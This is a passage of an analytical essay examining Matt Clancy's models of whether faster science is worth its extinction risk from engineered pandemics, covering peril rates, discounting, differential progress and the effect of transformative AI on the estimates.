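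One commenter answered that this assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the value of a future grows in proportion to the number of happy people in it. Many philosophers, and most of the public, don't hold this view. But the second model's break-even of 19,000 world-years doesn't require a larger population. Ten billion people ten times as rich as today's would produce about 2.7 world-years of welfare each year, and would pass 19,000 in around 7,000 years. The argument therefore only requires caring equally about each generation and thinking humanity could last that long, which is roughly the time since the first cities.

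Clancy writes that a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy would make the future worth at least a million world-years. At that value, one extra dangerous year would mean an expected loss of 1.6 world-years on the superforecasters' extinction rate, over 50 times the benefit of a year of science. So on their figures, the benefits of science outweigh its risks only for people who limit how much the far future can count, or who distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. Clancy distrusts such calculations, compares his models to thought experiments, and is reluctant to extrapolate them far beyond historical experience.

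### If progress also brings the end closer

Clancy's calculation depends on which dates science can change. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examined the same issue without modeling any particular danger. Suppose the world skips ahead by a year, so that every later stage of progress arrives a year early. If humanity's end comes on a date that progress can't affect, people miss one year at today's standard of living and gain one at the end, at the highest standard they ever reach. If progress continues for a long time, the gain is much larger than the loss. But if the end also comes a year early, there is no extra year to make up for the one people missed.

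Ord concludes that the case for advancing progress depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward, and that people know too little to assume it doesn't. Discounting can hide this problem by giving that end almost no weight.

In Clancy's model, science has no effect on when the present regime ends. Much of the harm from extinction risk would disappear if science hastened a good ending, such as a technology that removed the threat. Hastening a bad ending would add a harm that the model leaves out.

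Transformative AI is the most likely ending in Clancy's own figures. The Unjournal's evaluators criticized him for neglecting the risks of AI while counting all the benefits of science. Clancy's defense is that academic science has little effect on the pace of AI. That may be enough when only ordinary deaths are at stake, but once extinction is included, the effect must be very small for the defense to hold. If the future is worth 19,000 world-years, a year of science loses its whole benefit if it raises the chance of extinction by 1.6 in a million, whatever the cause.

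## What the model implies for steering science and for science done with AI

The extinction results assume that a year of science brings the time of perils a year closer and changes nothing else about the danger. Clancy doubts this, because the danger may arrive on the same date whatever happens to science, better science may make it less severe, or faster science may end it sooner. He relies on these possibilities when he argues that the risk of extinction shouldn't stop a funder from speeding up science.

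### If it is too late to delay the danger

Scientists may already have published all the biology that matters, with only an AI system that can help people use it still missing. In that case, companies would build the system on their own schedule, and a pause in academic science would delay the benefits of research without delaying the danger. In Clancy's simple model, using the domain experts' peril rate, a year of science has an impact multiple of 305 if the danger has already begun and nobody can delay it, and 227 if a pause could still delay it by a year. No peril rate short of certain death makes the first multiple negative, because the same risk, including any risk of extinction, applies with or without the pause.

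Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the chance of being too late was about 50:50, but noted that he is an economist, not a biologist. Some of the most worried forecasters in the XPT may hold a similar view. When Clancy tried to fit his model to roughly the 90th percentile of the biosecurity experts, he got a yearly chance of an engineered pandemic of about 0.75% before 2030 and 0.34% over the following two decades. This looks more like a danger that has already begun than one that will begin in 2037.

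However, even if scientists already know enough to start the time of perils, later discoveries could raise the yearly risk further. Clancy's calculation excludes this possibility by keeping the peril rate the same in both worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, in which an AI model matched expert virologists years before most of the experts expected, supports the part of his argument about AI, but it isn't evidence that further biology would be harmless.

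### Whether better science could lower the risk

Reforms might improve the quality of science as well as its speed. Clancy calculates how much a reform that gains one year of progress would have to cut the yearly extinction risk to offset the danger it adds. The reform adds one dangerous year, and so one year's extinction risk. A permanent cut reduces the risk in every dangerous year, and there are 50 of those on average if the present epistemic regime has a 2% chance of ending each year. The cut therefore has to be about one fiftieth, or 2%, of the yearly risk.

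Clancy's estimate of how much science can reduce the danger is much lower. A year of science lengthens lives by about 0.26%, and he assumes that a year of better science would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics by the same proportion. Over 50 years, that offsets only about an eighth of the added extinction risk. In his second model, the break-even future rises by 17%, to about 22,000 world-years with the superforecasters' figures and 111 with the experts'.

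Clancy calls 0.26% arguably a lower bound, because researchers quickly switch to working on a crisis. But he suspects that one year's work on an unfamiliar threat might achieve little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that AIDS took a long time to bring under control, and that the research behind the mRNA vaccines for covid-19 had been going on for decades.

Clancy also looked for evidence that capable institutions protect people. Robert Tucker Omberg and Alex Tabarrok found almost no relationship between a 2019 index of countries' readiness for epidemics and what happened during covid-19. Countries with more capable governments vaccinated sooner and had fewer excess deaths, but the result for deaths was statistically significant only after they controlled for demography and development. Clancy treats this as modest evidence, which seems generous given how many relationships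 they tested.

He also has a theoretical argument that speed favors defense. New capabilities are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them *T* years before small groups do. If the stock of capabilities grows at a rate *g*, large groups have (1 + *g*)^*T* times as many as small ones. Clancy assumes that a share *s* of capabilities is useful for defense and a share *o* for attack, and that only small groups attack. This gives

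defense / offense = (*s* / *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

With *T* at 20 years, the last factor is 1.49 if *g* is 2% and 1.81 if it is 3%. A lasting increase in the growth rate from 2% to 3% would therefore improve the ratio by about 22%.

AI could shrink this advantage by giving small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The factor then becomes

1 / ((1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*)

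(The report prints +1 instead of the final +*x*, which must be a slip, because that formula would give the wrong answer even with no help from AI.) If *x* is one half, the factors fall to 1.20 and 1.29, and faster growth improves the ratio by only about 8%. Whether AI narrows the gap this much depends on whom it helps most. In a January 2025 *What's New Under the Sun* post subtitled "It can go either way", Clancy considers whether prediction technologies help novices or experts more.

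The ratio counts only capabilities, though, and one means of attack could outweigh several means of defense. It also leaves out attacks by governments. It improves only if science stays faster, so one extra year of progress would not change it for long.

### Getting through the danger sooner

Science might also produce something that ends the time of perils. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an example in which the danger starts in year 10 and a cure-all arrives in year 30. If science went twice as fast, the danger would start in year 5 and the cure-all would arrive in year 15, so people would live through 10 dangerous years instead of 20.

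Clancy's evidence is that research follows need. Across 107 groups of diseases, funding from the US National Institutes of Health roughly tracks the number of deaths each group causes. The budgets of its institutes usually change slowly, but the infectious disease institute's budget grew sharply during the AIDS epidemic and again in the 2000s, when officials feared bioterrorism. Covid-19 drew more clinical trials than would be expected even from its potential death toll, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about it. Clancy expects a similar surge in research if engineered pandemics become an obvious threat. The XPT forecasters also expected the yearly risk to fall after 2050, although he could not tell whether they thought technology or better preparation would reduce it.

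Rodriguez suggested in the interview that if the danger came earlier, people might be less prepared and each year of it might be worse. Clancy agreed that anyone relying on stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring would want more time to build them. But someone who thinks vaccines did more than lockdowns against covid-19 might prefer to get the technology sooner. Clancy put the chance that racing to safety would work at 50:50. The covid-19 evidence mostly shows that scientists change subject quickly. It is weaker evidence that they can find a solution quickly without decades of earlier work to build on.

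### The 6% estimate

Clancy treats these uncertainties as largely independent and multiplies them. He gives a 25% chance that the domain experts are right about the danger, a 50% chance that it is not too late to delay it, and a 50% chance that science cannot bring safety:

25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

Clancy concludes there is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, and a better than 90% chance that it is good for people.

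Clancy concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, because the losses in the 6% could outweigh the gains in the rest. He prefers not to calculate an expected value, but multiplying 6.25% by the experts' extinction rate gives an average extinction risk of about 0.0014% a year. With the benefits in his second model, a year of science then breaks even if the future is worth roughly 2,000 world-years. Ten billion people ten times as rich as today's would produce that much welfare in under 800 years. So someone could accept all of Clancy's probabilities and still think a year of science isn't worth the risk.

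That sum counts only the cases in which science adds danger and gives no protection. The table also includes the other cases, and its figures are the change in the expected number of years people spend in danger. It assumes that the experts are right, that the danger starts in year 15 and would last 20 years if science can end it, and that the present regime has a 2% chance of ending each year.

| | One extra year of science | Science 10% faster from now on |
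|---|---|---|
| Start can be delayed, science can't end the danger | +0.75 | +1.0 |
| Start can be delayed, science can end it | +0.25 | −0.6 |
| Too late to delay, science can't end it | 0 | 0 |
| Too late to delay, science can end it | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Average, with all four equally likely | +0.13 | −0.3 |

One extra year of science brings the start and end of the dangerous period forward together, so it doesn't shorten the period. On average it still adds a little danger, and it breaks even if the future is worth about 4,000 world-years. A lasting 10% increase in the speed of science brings the start forward by 1.4 years and the end by 3.2. With Clancy's probabilities, that reduces the expected time in danger, so a more valuable future would be a reason to speed up.

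This helps his case, because the reforms he wants to fund are meant to improve science permanently. His pause comparison covers only a single year, so it can't show this advantage. But the result depends on a guess that science has a 50% chance of being able to end the danger. If the chance is below about 30%, even a permanent speedup adds danger on average.

### Speed and safety as separate goals

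Clancy recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own grants, and give somewhat more weight to speed. He thinks someone judging a reform can usually set aside its effect on biological risk, except in fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research. In that field, scientists give organisms new or stronger abilities to study them.

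He compares this to climate policy. A government can lower taxes to encourage growth and subsidize renewable energy to cut emissions, instead of holding back growth to cut them. Economists generally prefer a separate policy for each problem. That requires policies that work on each one. Clancy says he believes they exist but leaves the details to further research.

Open Philanthropy adopted much of this approach. While Clancy was writing the report, his program assumed by default that a grant to speed up science might do harm, and it focused partly on social science, which few people expect to be misused. Afterwards, it assumed that faster science was probably good, began consulting the biosecurity team about its plans, and started a small line of work on reducing technological risks. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the motto was now "safe acceleration". Some colleagues still doubted that faster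 science was good by itself, but most thought it was good when combined with safety work.

That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a combination of acceleration and safety work can be good overall even when the acceleration does harm. In that case a funder should pay only for the safety work. Funders need to know whether acceleration is still worthwhile once the safety work is in place.

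Safety work can change whether faster science is worthwhile. Experts in the forecasting study thought safeguards could cut the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic by nearly three-quarters. That forecast wasn't about extinction, but if safeguards cut the extinction rate by the same proportion, the expected harm from an extra year of danger would fall to about a quarter, and the break-even future would be nearly four times as large. The two goals therefore interact more than Clancy's advice implies, because faster science is a better bet once the safeguards are working.

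Differential progress means speeding protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in 2002, favored slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Clancy's plan includes part of this, since he would pay for protective work. But he would also go ahead with reforms that nobody can aim at particular technologies, such as changes to visa rules, while a strict supporter of differential progress would spend the money elsewhere.

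Von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful techniques apart for more than a decade, but Clancy points out that even a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. Differential progress looks like the better policy for research that funders can choose project by project, but it is mostly a reason to do nothing about immigration or peer review.

Clancy has kept the two goals separate in his later writing. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), he estimates the value of a one-time increase in American growth from 2% to 2.1%. He counts about $765 billion in extra income and $479 billion in longer lives, and deducts nothing for new dangers. His $120 million fund at Coefficient Giving is under the same managing director as the organization's US AI policy work, so one person oversees both speeding up technology and managing some of its risks.

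### If AI ends the present regime sooner

Most of the model's 2% discount rate is the 1.6% yearly chance of transformative AI, which amounts to a 27.5% chance by 2043. Clancy chose that figure from the middle of the range given by the panel that judged an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI. The panel had put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, or 0.5% to 2.9% a year.

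The results are very sensitive to this choice. The table shows the effect of raising the yearly chance that the regime ends to 5% (*p* = 0.95). Clancy doesn't report the last two rows. They come from putting new values into the formula for his simple model, and they leave out extinction.

| Yearly chance the regime ends | Wait for benefits | Multiple with no time of perils | Multiple with domain experts' *d* |
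|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74 years | 331 | 239 |
| 5% | 74 years | 4 | −7 |
| 5% | 30 years | 28 | 17 |

At the higher rate, the chance that the regime lasts until the benefits arrive falls from 22% to about 2%, and the regime is likely to end soon after they begin. The danger starts in year 15, so the higher rate reduces it much less. With the domain experts' peril rate, science does more harm than good once the yearly chance of the regime ending exceeds about 3.7%. The top of the panel's range, plus Clancy's allowance for other upheavals, comes to 3.3%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is only slightly more likely than that would conclude that science does net harm, even when counting only ordinary deaths. With the superforecasters' figures, the multiple stays positive, at 3.5.

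Science could achieve more than a multiple of 4 suggests, because the model leaves out any benefits that earlier discoveries bring after the regime ends. A shorter regime also makes it harder for better science to offset its own risk. At 5% a year, the cut in yearly extinction risk has to be about 5% instead of 2%.

AI could also shorten the wait for benefits. If the regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, a 30-year wait is short enough to make science worthwhile again on the experts' figures. So if we consider only ordinary deaths, an early transformation by AI is a reason against faster science only if useful technology keeps spreading slowly until then.

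### When AI does the research

Clancy is skeptical that AI will change the economy as suddenly as some of his colleagues expect. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of explosive economic growth, meaning around 20% a year. He described invention as a thousand tasks. As machines take over some, people concentrate on the rest, and those remaining tasks can slow the whole process. Computers have already become vastly more powerful at the tasks they can do, without a noticeable jump in economic growth.

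His other comparison is with countries about 50 years behind the United States in technology. They can copy existing machines and methods, yet even the most successful have grown at about 10% a year. Testing a drug takes time, people have to retrain, and institutions resist change. Clancy said he would take explosive growth more seriously if AI spread quickly through many industries, or if scientific teams began to shrink because researchers were giving coauthors' work to machines.

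AI has since taken on some of the work of discovery. Anthropic (2026) described a case in which physicists had calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter off one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours. Theoretical physics suits this kind of automation because checking a proof doesn't require a trial or a factory. Biology usually takes longer, and its products still have to reach patients.

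If Clancy is right about these obstacles, AI will speed up discovery more than it speeds up the spread of technology. In his model, that spread accounts for 54 of the 74 years before the benefits arrive. With a 5% yearly chance of the regime ending and no time of perils, halving the other 20 years would raise the multiple from 4 to about 6, while halving the 54 years would raise it to about 13.
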